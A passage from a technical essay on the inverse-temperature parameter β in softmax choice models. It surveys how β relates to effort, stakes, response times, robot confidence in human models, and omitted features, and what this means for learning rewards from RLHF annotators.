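The derivation also assumes that choices are random without explaining why. Analysts maximise entropy to avoid adding assumptions of their own, but a real person may accept less than the best option in a much more orderly way. Herbert Simon introduced the idea of "satisficing", in which a person takes any option above a threshold. Such a person would never take an option below it, whereas the softmax rule gives every option some chance of being chosen.

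A second derivation puts a price on thinking. The chooser picks the probabilities that maximise

average reward − (1/β) × information

where the information measures how far the choices depart from what the person would do without thinking. If that default is an even split, the solution is the ordinary softmax rule, and 1/β is the price of one unit of information. Pitis credits versions of this result to Ortega and Braun (2013) and to Matějka and McKay (2015). *Homogeneity Bias* mentions a related model by Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in which people perfectly maximise utility minus the effort of carrying out a strategy.

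With a gap of one unit and a β of 0.85, the annotator gives up 1.18 units of reward for each nat of information (about 1.44 bits). Picking A 80% of the time instead of 70% would add 0.10 units of reward but require another 0.11 nats, so the annotator would lose 0.13 units to gain 0.10. The annotator therefore does best to stop at 70%. If tiredness doubles the reward given up per nat, β halves and the best share of A falls to 60%.

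The default can favor one option. The log-odds of A equal β times the gap plus the log-odds of A under the default. Suppose this annotator picks the left-hand reply 70% of the time when not thinking. They will pick A 84% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right. As thinking takes more effort, their choices depend less on the replies and more on which side of the screen each one is on.

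Pitis instead interprets the softmax rule as reflecting the value of being able to choose. A set of options is worth the average reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. The added term is an "option premium" for selecting an outcome rather than having it imposed. When the default is an even split, this objective differs from the effort-based one only by a constant, so the two lead to identical choices but value the situation differently. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, choosing between them is worth 0.60 to an annotator who spends effort on information, which is less than receiving A for certain. With the option premium it is worth 1.42, which is more.

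Choices between A and B can't show which description is correct. But Pitis offers the premium as a principle for designing artificial agents and doesn't claim that it describes people. The theory also assumes that choosing has value.

### How evidence builds up

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes what happens while a person decides, which neither derivation does. It is the kind of random walk that Echenique and colleagues use to interpret response times. The total evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a steady average rate, while noise with variance s² per unit of time pushes it up and down. The chooser picks A when the total reaches an upper bound, a, and B when it reaches a lower bound, −a, and a cautious person has bounds far from zero.

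In perception tasks, the direction of the drift depends on which answer is correct. For choices about value, *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (2019) describes a natural version in which the drift is the difference between the options' utilities. A sensitivity k allows for people who pick up this difference quickly or slowly, so the drift is k times the reward gap. *Idiosyncratic choice bias in decision tasks naturally emerges from neuronal network dynamics* (2018) gives the probability of reaching the upper bound first, which in this notation is

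P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ak × gap / s²))

This is the two-option softmax rule with

β = 2ak / s²

The average decision time is

(a / (k × gap)) × tanh(ak × gap / s²)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At a gap of 0.5 and with s = 1, four choosers compare as follows:

| Caution (a) | Sensitivity (k) | β | Share of A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 62% | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
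| 1 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 73% | 0.23 |

The choosers in the first two rows have the same choice probabilities, although one decides quickly from clear evidence and the other takes four times as long with weak evidence. In the last two rows, the quick chooser improves in two different ways. Doubling their caution raises β to 2 but nearly quadruples the decision time. Doubling their sensitivity, perhaps through training, raises β just as much and slightly shortens the decision time. Only greater caution counts as more effort, but we can't tell from β alone whether caution or sensitivity has changed.

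Caution can also look like strong preference. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the utility an analyst infers from choice frequencies is an underlying "neural utility" multiplied by the chooser's threshold, so a cautious person appears to care more about every difference between options. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) similarly treats the reward sensitivity in a softmax model as proportional to the chooser's caution.

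Response times can help separate caution from drift, but drift is the product of sensitivity and the reward gap. Someone who chooses slowly and erratically may have trouble seeing the gap, or may see clearly that it is small. The noise adds no further way to tell people apart, because multiplying caution (a), sensitivity (k) and noise (s) by the same number changes neither choices nor response times. Researchers therefore usually set s to 1, as *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) does.

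That paper's version also lets the drift vary between occasions, which limits how much more thinking can help. Suppose the drift averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It then points towards B on about 16% of occasions, and on those occasions someone who thought for an unlimited time would still pick B. They could therefore choose A at most about 84% of the time, and their choices would no longer follow the softmax rule exactly.

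### Raising the stakes

If β reflects effort, it should change with the stakes. An experiment could test this by multiplying all rewards by a factor c > 1, leaving everything else the same, and comparing the choices. If β stays fixed, the log-odds are also multiplied by c. If the higher stakes make the chooser more careful, β rises and the log-odds grow by more than a factor of c.

A result of exactly c would not rule out effort, however. If each unit of information has a constant price, the chooser buys more of it when the rewards grow, but β stays the same because β is one over the price. Other assumptions about effort predict an increase smaller than c. The table shows what each predicts when the rewards double for an annotator who starts with 70% for A and a gap of one unit:

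| Assumption | Log-odds after doubling | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Caution rises by half | 2.54 | 93% |
| The accepted average loss stays the same | 1.73 | 85% |
| The price of information stays the same (fixed β) | 1.69 | 84% |
| The price rises in proportion to the information already used | 1.09 | 75% |
| The amount of information stays the same | 0.85 | 70% |

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested the fixed-β prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000). They used two-player games in which each player has two moves and has to stay unpredictable. In standard game theory, multiplying all the payoffs in such a game does not change how people should play. If players follow the softmax rule with a fixed β, however, larger payoffs should change their play systematically. The researchers found "little support" for this prediction. A version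 of the model that allowed for differences between players fitted significantly better. The result also counts against the idea that β rises with the stakes, since play should then have changed even more.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes much further. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems on which people commonly make systematic errors. A correct answer could earn some students 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, and others 13,000 shillings, which was more than the median student's monthly income. Students offered the larger bonus took 39% longer to respond on average, with increases between 24% and 52% depending on the task.

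Their answers hardly improved. The only significant gain was on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. Questions on this test have an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the participant has to find the price of the ball. Across the tasks, between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong at the highest stakes. On the two most abstract tasks, the researchers could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. They also asked 68 economists and students for predictions, who on average expected the very large bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

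A fixed β cannot fit these numbers. In a card puzzle about checking the ages of people drinking in a bar, 59% of answers were correct with the ordinary bonus. Even if the larger bonus felt only ten times as valuable, the softmax rule predicts that at least 97% would be correct, but only about 62% were. Students may also have wanted to be right for its own sake, in which case their total reward grew by a smaller factor than their pay. But for that factor to be as low as two, being right would have to be worth more than a month's income to them.

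Enke and colleagues conclude that many of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort. In the drift-diffusion model, a student with the wrong approach drifts towards the wrong answer. More caution widens the bounds, which makes a correct answer even less likely. With a drift of −0.5, the student answers correctly 38% of the time if the bounds are at 0.5, but only 27% if they are at 1. On the two most abstract tasks, performance was slightly lower at high stakes, though not significantly. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, by contrast, further thought can reverse the direction of the evidence, for instance when a student checks the obvious answer and finds that the prices don't add up.

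These problems were chosen because people get them wrong in the same way, so they are a hard case for the effort reading. Extra care might help more with ordinary comparisons, where errors are closer to random. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) studied a simpler task, in which participants learned which key to press for each image. The study measured effort as the number of bits of information a participant's key presses carried about the images.

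In one experiment, 119 people had one second to respond on each trial. The right key usually earned 2.5 cents in one block and 0.025 cents in the other, and people's key presses carried more information in the block with higher pay. In another experiment, with 97 people, key presses carried more information with a two-second pause between trials than with no pause. The researchers had predicted this, because without a pause, time spent thinking delays the next chance to earn something.

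In all four of their experiments, the best-fitting model had a price of information that rose as people used more of it. This supports a cost of thinking but not a constant β. With a rising price, the log-odds should grow by less than the rewards, as in the fourth row of the table.

The experiment on pay also shows how hard it is to know c. In the low-pay block, pressing the right key instead of a wrong one was worth an average of 0.0008 cents, so someone who cared only about money should have made no effort, but people did. To fit the data, Liu, Gershman and Bari had to assume that a correct response in this block felt 75% as rewarding as one in the high-pay block, an assumption they call ad hoc. If it is roughly right, a hundredfold increase in pay raised the reward of a correct response by only a third.

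Together, the experiments give good evidence that people think longer or more precisely when they have more to gain, but little evidence that β rises with the stakes. When accuracy improved at all, it generally improved much less than it would have with a fixed β and the same payments.

### Inferring a reward from low effort

A careless choice is weak evidence about which option is better, because careless people often err. If β depends on the reward, the choice is also evidence that the chooser didn't care much which option they got, because otherwise they would have chosen more carefully.

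Suppose a learner knows that A is better than B but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2, and considers both equally likely. The chooser then picks B. If β is 1 in both cases, the probability of the smaller gap rises to 76%. Now suppose instead that β equals the gap, so a person with more at stake is more careful. Picking B would then be very unlikely at a gap of 2, so the probability of the smaller gap rises to 96%.

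This rules out the common shortcut of estimating β once and holding it fixed while learning the reward. In the calibration task described earlier, with one point at stake, a person who picked the better option 90% of the time had a β of 2.20 per point. Suppose that person picks A 70% of the time in the real task. With β fixed, the learner infers a gap of 0.39 points, but if β is proportional to the gap, the true gap is 0.62. If the person instead picks A 99.9% of the time, the learner infers a gap of 3.14 points when the true one is 1.77. When β is proportional to the gap, holding it fixed therefore makes the learner underestimate gaps below one point and overestimate gaps above it.

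The learner has to estimate the reward and the effort together. For each candidate reward function, it works out how much effort a person with that reward would make, converts the effort into a β, and then calculates how probable the observed choices are. It therefore needs a model of how effort responds to reward. Nobody has a general one, and the Nairobi results suggest that it would have to differ from task to task.

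A three-option comparison can partly check such a model. If the annotator picks A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, a constant β implies that they pick A over C 84% of the time, as in the section on near-indifference. A β proportional to the gap implies 97%, because the annotator also takes more care when the gap is larger. This check assumes that people adjust their effort to the gap itself, but they can't know its exact size before thinking about it. They are more likely to respond to signs of importance, such as a question about chest pain. All three comparisons would then get about the same care, and the rate would be close to 84%.

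How much effort people put into a choice depends on what they themselves stand to gain or lose. A household that rushes through a comparison of electricity plans probably expects the choice to make little difference to its bills. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a reason to rush even when the reply could do a stranger serious harm. If the learner treats the annotator's haste as a sign that the question is unimportant, it will infer the smallest reward gaps from the most tired or worst-paid annotators. Records of workload and pay could help by giving the learner another explanation for low effort. Without them, it is safer not to infer a reply's importance from how carefully an annotator judged it.

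### Planning budgets in place of β

Another approach models the thinking directly instead of using β to measure effort. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object that in the softmax rule, an action's probability depends on its true value but not on how hard that value is to find. They imagine someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is easy to see. In a second maze with the same rewards and distances, the route to the orange star is harder to work out, and the person goes to the blue star. Because only the difficulty of finding the route has changed, no single β explains both choices.

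Their model gives each person a planning budget, such as the number of steps they look ahead. The learner calculates what a person would do with each possible budget, then finds the goals and the mix of budgets that best explain the observed behaviour. For planning methods that improve an answer step by step, evaluating every budget takes only as much computation as evaluating the largest one, because a search to depth 20 passes through all the shallower searches on the way.

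Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks:

| Task | What the budget counts | Accuracy with a planning budget | Accuracy of the main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people walking through mazes | Steps of looking ahead | 44% | 20% |
| Human players describing colours to a partner | Rounds of reasoning about the partner | 82.7% to 84.0% | 83.5% to 83.9% |
| Human chess | Positions searched | about 44.2% | 43.6% to 43.8% |

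The researchers generated the maze data with their own model, so its large advantage there shows that the method can work, but not that people plan this way. The simulated people looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. The budget model recovered these depths almost perfectly, while the fitted β did not differ significantly between them, which shows how uninformative β can be about effort.

With human data, predictions improved very little or not at all. In the colour game, even a model with no reasoning about the partner reached 83.3%. For chess, the alternative model also used search and had a fitted parameter for how far players explore beyond their first instincts, so the result isn't a direct comparison with the softmax rule.

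In chess, the estimated budgets rose with the time allowed per game and with the opponent's strength, as the effort reading predicts. They also rose with the player's own rating, which is harder to interpret. A strong player may think for longer or may get more from each second, so a budget can combine effort and expertise, just as β does.

The main benefit of modeling the annotator's budget is that the learner doesn't treat a failure to find something as indifference to it. Suppose replies A and B both contain code, and B has a bug that would delete the user's files but takes ten minutes to find. An annotator who spends one minute on each comparison will pick B about half the time. From these choices, a learner using the softmax rule with a fixed β would infer that the bug hardly matters to the annotator. A learner that accounted for the budget would infer only that the annotator hadn't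 found the bug, and it could point the bug out and ask again.

That requires a model of how people search for flaws in a reply. Researchers have well-understood search methods for mazes and chess, which they can stop after any number of steps, but they have no comparable account of how an annotator reads an essay. A learner could still use a rough substitute, such as comparing the annotator's answers after one minute and after ten. If the share of answers favoring A rises from 50% to 95%, the earlier answers reflected how long the bug takes to find, and the learner should estimate the reward gap from the later ones.

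## Confidence of the learner in its model of the person

A learner that has an accurate model of how annotators search for bugs can use it in place of β. More often, the learner has no better model and can only detect that its current one fits badly. On the model-confidence reading, β measures this fit, so a low value means that the learner's model describes the annotator poorly. The annotator may still be careful and skilled.

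Suppose other data have led the learner to score A five units above B. With β = 1, it expects the annotator to pick A 99.3% of the time. The actual rate of 70% fits only if β is about 0.17. On this reading, the learner should conclude that its scores miss something about these two replies, not that the annotator made thirty mistakes, and it should rely on the scores less until it knows more.

### Three kinds of confidence

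Researchers use "confidence" for three things: the chooser's certainty about a choice, the learner's trust in the chooser's skill, and the learner's trust in its own model. Suppose a pedestrian is walking to a café that is missing from a delivery robot's map. The pedestrian is sure where to go and takes the shortest route, so certainty and skill are both high. But the robot's model assumes that everyone is heading for a place on the map, so its predictions for this pedestrian deserve little trust.

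*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) writes the softmax rule with a parameter α in place of β. It describes α as "the degree of confidence we have in" an expert's ability to choose actions with high value. This is confidence in the expert's skill, not in the learner's model of the expert. The paper assumes that the expert is trying to maximise some reward from the set under consideration. It also treats α as given, so surprising behaviour never lowers it.

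*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets a separate β for every answer. This β also represents trust in the feedback, but it does not depend on how well the learner has predicted the annotator.

### A drone that updates β as a person walks

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) renamed β "model confidence". They studied a small drone crossing a room where a person is walking. The drone predicts the person's movements by assuming that the person wants to reach a known place by the most direct route. These predictions can fail if the person avoids an obstacle that the drone hasn't detected, or paces about while on the phone.

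The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every movement:

new P(β) = P(movement | β) × old P(β) / Σ P(movement | b) × old P(b)

where the sum runs over all the values b that β might take. A movement that the model predicts well shifts the probabilities towards high values, and a surprising one shifts them towards low values.

A simplified example with only two possible values of β, 0.05 and 10, shows how fast the drone's estimate can change. A person ten metres from the goal takes one-metre steps in any of four directions. The reward for each step is minus the sum of its length and the remaining distance to the goal. The drone initially considers both values of β equally likely. A step directly towards the goal has a probability of 26% if β is 0.05 and almost 100% if β is 10, so after two such steps the probability that β is 10 has risen to 93.5%.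 The person then steps sideways, which has a probability of 25% if β is 0.05 and about 1 in 40,000 if β is 10. The probability that β is 10 drops to about 0.1%.

Between updates, Fisac and colleagues move the probabilities slightly towards an even spread over all values. This smoothing allows β to change over time and gives older observations less weight. They include it because a model that fails in one part of the room may work well in another. If each smoothing step replaces a tenth of the current belief with an even split, three more direct steps bring the probability that β is 10 back up to 79%, compared with 7% without smoothing.

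The drone predicts where the person will go by applying the softmax rule step by step at every position the person could reach and averaging the results over its belief about β. The predictions form a narrow path to the goal when β is probably high and spread out in all directions when it is probably low. The drone rejects any point in its plan where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%, so it generally leaves more room when the predictions are wider.

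Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three environments. They then simulated a drone flying through each environment while they replayed the recordings. They compared a drone that inferred β with one that kept it fixed at 0.05 and one that kept it fixed at 10:

| Environment | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The drone knows the goal and nothing is in the way | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
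| The person avoids a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about | Greatest with inferred β | Shortest with inferred β |
| The person walks to two known goals and then to an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

Inferring β therefore did no harm when the model was right and helped when it was wrong, although with the unknown goal it saved time without increasing the distance. The two fixed values were deliberately extreme, which weakens the comparison, since a moderate value such as 1 might have done nearly as well. The people's movements were also recorded beforehand, so they couldn't react to the drone as they would in person.

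The drone with β fixed at 0.05 also came closer to people near the spill, which is surprising because its predictions were the widest. One possible reason is that a low β describes someone who wanders aimlessly rather than someone whose destination is unknown. In the simplified example, the chance of four direct steps in a row is about 0.5% at β = 0.05. That is below the collision threshold, so a drone could plan to fly through a spot that the person will reach by walking straight ahead. A low β spreads the predictions over more directions, but it can also assign too much probability to the person staying nearby.

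### Confidence in other predictors

The same idea works for predictors that contain no reward. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies it to a neural network that predicts how human drivers will steer and accelerate. The network gives a mean and a variance for each future action, and the method divides the variance by β. The prediction is unchanged at β = 1, and its standard deviation is 5.8 times as large at β = 0.03, the lowest value allowed. Because the model has no reward for the driver to follow closely or loosely, this β can only describe the predictor.

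The method was tested on two recorded traffic scenes. In the first, a car makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane while a simulated self-driving car approaches at 21 metres per second. With the original predictions, the self-driving car detected the danger 10.49 metres before the stop line, braked as hard as it could and crashed. With predictions that used β, it detected the danger 52.46 metres before the line and stopped comfortably. In the second scene, a driver moved past a stop sign while neighbouring cars waited, and using β increased the detection distance from 5.83 to 47.8 metres.

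These are large improvements, but Nakamura and Bansal picked the two scenes because the network was likely to predict them badly. They also adjusted the lowest β by hand until the car behaved safely in both without being too cautious. The scenes show that the method can prevent a crash, but not how often it would make a car brake unnecessarily.

Unnecessary caution is a problem when several people share a small space. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) infer β together with each person's goal, using software that can update its prediction for one person about 125 times a second. In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people, the predictions at first covered most of the free floor, and the robot hardly moved. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast movements for anyone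 the camera detected as standing still. There were still some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. Inferring β made the robot more careful when its model failed, but couldn't make up for the model's faults.

### How long it takes to notice

A drop in β protects people only if it comes early enough. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates the shortest time in which a robot could detect that its model is wrong. In the paper's example, a robot in a bookshop assumes that a customer is walking to the door. It considers two values of β, 0 and 1, and observes the customer about every 0.45 seconds.

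Starting from even odds, the robot took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, to assign 90% probability to β being 0. A customer walking at 0.6 metres per second covers between half a metre and 1.6 metres in that time. Detection was fast in the open space near the door, where the customer could walk directly away from the door, and slow in a cramped corner, where every free path could also have led to the door. It also took longer if the robot started with more confidence in its model.

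These times are lower limits, because the calculation assumes the customer moves in whatever way reveals the error soonest. Bajcsy and colleagues advise designers to make robots update their plans faster than this and behave more cautiously in confined spaces.

The time also depends on which values of β the robot considers. In the earlier example with four directions, one sideways step shifts the odds towards β = 0 by a factor of about 10,000 if the other candidate is β = 10, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it is β = 1. With the higher value, the robot detects real changes almost at once, but it also loses confidence whenever someone steps around a puddle.

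### When no candidate reward fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that learns what a person wants and uses the inverse temperature β to judge whether its candidate rewards explain the person's behaviour. The robot has a set of candidate rewards and keeps a joint probability for each pair of a reward and a β. If one reward explains the behaviour well, the pair of that reward and a high β gets a high probability. If the most probable β is below a threshold under every candidate, the right reward is probably missing from the set.

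Bobu and colleagues give every vector of reward weights a length of 1 because, by the scaling proof, this comparison would be meaningless if the rewards could have any size. They use 19 such vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

In their case studies, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The candidate rewards covered the speed of the movement and the cup's distance from the table and from a laptop.

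| What people tried to show | Among the candidates? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right reward with a high β, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | A low β for every reward |
| The same, from another starting position | No | A high β for avoiding the laptop, for some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear reward from a single demonstration, but the right one with a fairly high β from all 12 |

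The method worked as intended in the first two rows. In the third, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot was confident about a wrong reward. In the fourth, the best path under the reward pushed the cup down to the table immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked erratic even though the right reward was in the set.

The laptop row also shows how easily noise affects the estimate. The most probable β was about 100 for a single good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. Nothing was missing from the model. A β of 1 is still well above the values near 0.01 that the robot inferred when the right reward was missing, but a threshold between the two has to suit the task. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to choose it.

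When β is low, designers have to decide how the robot should respond. Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot working jointly with someone should stop and ask for clarification. A robot doing its own task near a person could ignore the correction. A robot that plans with its whole belief needs no special rule, since at β = 0 every reward predicts the same behaviour and the belief doesn't change. Ignoring the person is the riskiest of these responses, because a correction that the robot can't explain may be about something important.

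### Corrections by hand

Bobu and colleagues also let people correct the arm by pushing it while it moved. Estimating β and the reward jointly is too slow for this, so they use a shortcut:

β = k / (2λ × (effort used − least effort needed))

Effort is the squared force of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can apply force, and λ sets how heavily effort is penalized. The least effort is the smallest effort that would have changed the modelled features, such as the distance to the table, by the same amount. Someone who pushes the cup straight down gets a high β, while someone who mainly twists it upright and lowers it a little by accident gets a low one if the robot has no feature for the cup's angle.

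To interpret the estimates, the researchers collected corrections from 12 people whose aims they knew. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was trying to change. The robot uses these labelled examples to calculate the probability that a new correction is about something it can represent, and scales its learning by that probability. This β is therefore closer to one input of a trained classifier than to a direct measure of trust. The researchers could not yet automate the calibration, which matters for anyone applying the method to a new task.

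In the main user study, another 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. They adjusted either the cup's height above the table or its angle, and in two of the tasks the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. In those two, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and its reward weights changed less along the way (p = 0.0025). In the other two tasks, neither measure differed significantly.

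Participants also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they saw no significant difference in whether the robot did the task as they wanted or understood their wishes. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores what it can't explain avoids learning a false lesson about the table but still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

### Giving back control

Ignoring an unexplained input is more useful when the person can take over. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied an arm that a person steers with a keyboard while the robot guesses the goal and helps. They estimate a separate β for each goal the robot knows. In its simplest form, the estimate is

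β = t × k / (2 × excess cost)

where t is the number of time steps and k the number of dimensions in which the arm can move. The excess cost is how much worse the person's path so far, completed in the best possible way, is than the best path from the start. After 10 steps with a seven-jointed arm, an excess cost of 7 gives a β of 5, and an excess cost of 70 gives a β of 0.5. The person's share of control is 1/β, up to a maximum of 1. At β = 5 the person has 20% of the control, and at 0.5 all of it.

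Their experiments show why the probability of a goal is a poor substitute for β. If a path has a probability of one in a million under one goal and one in a billion under another, the robot assigns 99.9% probability to the first, although both goals explain the path very poorly. When an expert steered towards a goal the robot didn't know, its belief in a wrong goal quickly rose to nearly 100%, while β stayed low for every known goal. A robot that relied on the belief would have taken over completely and moved to the wrong place.

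In a study with 11 people and a simulated arm, the method worked about as well as standard assistance when the robot knew the goal. When people had a goal the robot did not know, or wanted to pour from a cup, the method led to less effort and error than standard assistance, mostly because the robot left them in control. Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task. Once the robot had learned from these, they needed less effort than without help.

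Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could mistake a very erratic operator with a familiar goal for someone with a new goal. It would then withdraw its help from the person who needs it most.

### Low β and poor fit

Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot can mistake a reward missing from its set for slight noise, particularly if it has many candidates and one fits by coincidence. They also concede that the robot can't tell whether a poor fit comes from its set of rewards or from the softmax rule. A person who plans only a few steps ahead may produce a low β under every reward, including the correct one. The robot would then look for a missing reward, even though the error comes from not modeling short-sighted planning.

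Both problems arise because β wasn't designed to test a model. It is the value that makes the model fit as well as possible, and the best fit can still be bad. Suppose two annotators each compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, 100 times per pair:

| Annotator | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 64 | 76 |
| Second | 70 | 70 | 70 |

In both rows, A wins 140 comparisons, B wins 100 and C wins 60. The Bradley–Terry estimates depend only on these totals, so the learner infers the same rewards and the same β for both annotators, even though the first follows the softmax rule almost exactly and the second doesn't. A chi-squared test, which compares the predicted counts with the observed ones, shows the difference. If the second annotator followed the rule, a mismatch this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

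A low β can come from a correct model of an erratic person, and a high β from a wrong model that happens to fit. When the learner has enough data, a direct test detects misfit better than β does. But β is useful after only a few observations, and the robot can respond to a low value immediately by predicting less precisely. A failed test shows that the model is wrong but doesn't provide a replacement. A robot could use β to adjust its caution from moment to moment, and run a direct test on its records to find out whether the model needs repair.

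Either method can miss an error if all the data come from similar situations. If Bobu's robot had learned from half of the paths that avoided both the person and the laptop, it would have predicted the other half well. Moving the laptop would have exposed the mistake, because people's paths would still have avoided their bodies but no longer the laptop. Bobu and colleagues likewise conclude that detecting a missing reward takes many varied observations when the set of candidates is large.

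This is a serious limitation for RLHF. A robot with only 19 candidate rewards may have none that fits the person's behavior, but a large neural network can assign almost any score to a reply. If the annotator picks A 70 times in 100, the network can fit the count perfectly at β = 1 by scoring A 0.85 higher. The learner in the opening example had reason for doubt only because it already had a score from other data. To use β as a warning, developers would have to estimate it on comparisons that the reward model wasn't trained on, preferably on different kinds of questions.

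### A separate β for each feature

Even a correct warning from a single β doesn't show which part of the model is at fault. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of a task its own coefficient. The exponent in the softmax rule becomes

Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i in a movement, θᵢ is its weight in the reward and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations attend to it. Someone might carry a cup upright every time but pass the laptop at varying distances. The coefficient for tilt would then be high and the one for the laptop low.

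The scaling problem applies to every feature, because the behaviour depends only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been too busy keeping the cup level. The same demonstrations cannot distinguish these two explanations, so the robot asks the person. It first compares the variation in each feature with the variation in simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore that feature. It then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations that take that distance into account.

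In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests gave the robot more accurate rewards than random requests or additional demonstrations did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with choices the person makes between two movements. The robot uses the same kind of analysis to generate pairs of movements that differ in the uncertain features.

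These βs describe the demonstrator's attention more than the robot's confidence in its model, but they make the robot's uncertainty specific enough to act on. They work only for features already on the robot's list. If people are keeping a cup away from their own bodies and the list contains only speed, the table and the laptop, the robot may detect that the distance to the laptop varies and ask about that instead of the distance to the body.

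## Features the model leaves out

The people who kept a cup away from their own bodies were acting consistently, but a robot that tracked only speed, the table and the laptop assigned them a low β. Many economists interpret β in general as reflecting such omissions. They take the random term ε to stand for whatever affects the choice but is missing from the analyst's model. On this reading, the annotator who picked B 30 times in 100 may have made no mistakes.

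### One annotator, two values of β

Suppose a learner models an annotator's choices between replies using each reply's accuracy, its length and the annotator's purpose for it that day, and estimates that β is 1. A second learner models the same choices using only accuracy, so the effects of length and purpose become part of the random term. If they quadruple the term's variance, its standard deviation doubles and the second learner's estimate of β is about 0.5, although the annotator hasn't changed.

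β falls by roughly half, not exactly half, because the sum of a Gumbel term and another random term is generally not Gumbel. In the first model, an accuracy gap of 2 gives the better reply an 88% chance of being chosen. If the omitted part follows a normal distribution, the same gap gives it a 71% chance in the second model, which corresponds to a β of 0.45.

Economists call β the "scale". *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) defines differences in scale between people as differences in how much factors outside the model affect them, relative to factors inside it. β therefore depends on both the person and the model. An annotator who judges replies mainly by their humour will have a low β in a model that measures only accuracy, but may have a high β in one that also measures humour.

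For some purposes the missing feature does little harm. Cramer's *Robustness of Logit Analysis* considers leaving out a feature that affects the outcome but is unrelated to the features in the model. The omission pushes the remaining coefficients towards zero, but in simulations the estimated effect of the included features on the outcome stayed about the same. The second learner could therefore still predict fairly well how much more often annotators would pick a reply if it became more accurate, though it couldn't predict what this annotator wants today.

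### Scale or taste

People also differ in what they care about. Suppose one annotator's choices give coefficients of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for kindness, and another's give 2 and 1. The second annotator may have the same tastes but be less affected by everything else, or may care twice as much about both qualities. If the second annotator's coefficients were 2 and 0.5, their tastes would have to differ, because changing β doesn't change the ratio between the coefficients. But the learner still wouldn't know whether their βs differed too.

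The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere and several colleagues have argued that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale. According to *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012), for example, novice consumers probably differ a great deal in the variance of the unobserved part of their utility, and methods that ignore this will overstate how much tastes differ.

In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and colleagues (2007) tried to measure differences in scale separately from differences in taste. In their model, a person's coefficients are the average tastes multiplied by a personal scale, plus individual deviations in taste. They fitted it to ten sets of survey choices about things such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza delivery, and compared it with the usual model, which has normally distributed tastes and no separate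 scale. A model with varying scale did better on all ten by two criteria that penalise extra parameters. It also better described two unusual kinds of people, those who nearly always followed a single feature and those whose choices looked almost random.

Differences in scale alone accounted for far more of the improvement in fit for medical decisions and mobile phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that these differences matter more when the options are complex.

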